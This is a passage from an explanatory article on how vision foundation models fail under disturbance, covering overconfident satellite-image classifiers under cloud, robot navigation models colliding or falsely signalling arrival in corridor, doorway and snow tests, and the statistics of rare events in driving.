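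At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule for rejecting low-confidence predictions rejected almost none. Thick cloud may hide what the model is supposed to identify, so low accuracy alone would not prove a visual weakness. High confidence is harder to justify, because a model could become less certain when the scene is hidden.

The researchers found a possible reason in the encoders' representations. Cloud and the other disturbances moved the satellite-trained encoders' representations less than the general encoders' representations, but the satellite-trained encoders lost just as much useful information. A representation that hardly moves may keep the classifier confident even after that information is lost.

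Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's scores to correct its confidence, could not offset the deterioration, and neither could combining several classifiers. A third common remedy roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Pretraining on more satellite images did not give these encoders an advantage in classifying clean images or protect them from simulated disturbances, so pretraining on data from the field of use does not always help. The study did not test new regions or sensors, where training on varied satellite images might help more.

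Models' rankings on clean images also poorly predicted their rankings under severe disturbance, whereas their order stayed stable on ImageNetV2. EarthShift and REOBench, two benchmarks that test satellite models under dozens of shifts, report only accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on geospatial models, and none reported a measure of calibration in this sense. Users comparing published scores therefore could not have seen the overconfidence.

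### Robots in corridors and snow

A navigation robot turns images into movement, so a visual error can end in a collision. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. A person first drove the robot along each route while it recorded pictures. The model then had to follow these pictures to the end of the route, using the robot's camera to estimate its position and choose the next movement.

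The table gives some of the results. In the doorway task, the robot had to pass two open doors and enter a third. The distances are averages, and a dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Model | Collisions in a 3.7-metre corridor | Collisions on a 28-metre office route | Distance from goal, doorway task | Distance from goal, snowy car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 runs | 5 of 10 | 0.9 m | 1.1 m |
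| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 3.1 m | 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8.0 m | 10.8 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 11.2 m | 4.8 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | – | 10.6 m | – |

NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in all five of their doorway runs, although they were on average 8 metres or more from the goal. The four models tested in snow also signalled arrival every time. Counting those signals as successes would have hidden most of the failures, so the researchers also measured distances and collisions.

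Unfamiliar surroundings explain only some of these results. Three models hit something in an ordinary corridor, a setting similar to their training data, and GNM ended almost as close to its goal in the snow as in the doorway task. Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few collisions and recoveries, and that similar-looking doors confuse the models more than snow does. They caution that weather and lighting changed along with the location.

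The researchers also added simulated motion blur and sun glare to the recorded route images, leaving the live camera images unchanged. In the corridor, GNM and ViNT still finished within about 0.6 metres of the goal on average. GNM recognized the goal in only one of three runs with blur and two of three with glare, compared with all three when the images were unaltered. This test controls the visual change better than the snow test does, but it covers one short route.

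A collision alone does not show that the image encoder failed, because the model may have recognized the scene but misjudged its position on the route or chosen a bad movement. The four-legged robot had a separate controller that prevented collisions, which removed one source of failure, but its results still depended on both recognition and route-following.

The navigation models are also a poor test of web-scale pretraining. GNM and ViNT were trained on only 70 and 80 hours of robot data, and later models used more complex designs without a comparable increase in data. Their failures therefore do not show how a robot would perform after training on much more, and more varied, visual data.

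### Rare events in driving

GNM could also still have a high collision rate despite its three successful runs in the corridor, because a robot that fails in 63% of runs would get through three without failing about 5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty of real-world tests limited the number of trials.

Cars can collect far more data, but the failures that matter most are much rarer. If a situation arises once every ten million kilometres, a test fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

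Crash records, like records of robot collisions, do not separate visual failures from other causes. A car may detect a pedestrian but brake too late, or miss the pedestrian in its camera images but stop because another sensor detected an obstacle. To measure visual failures, engineers would need camera recordings and the network's outputs from both crashes and ordinary driving, with independent labels for what the cameras showed.
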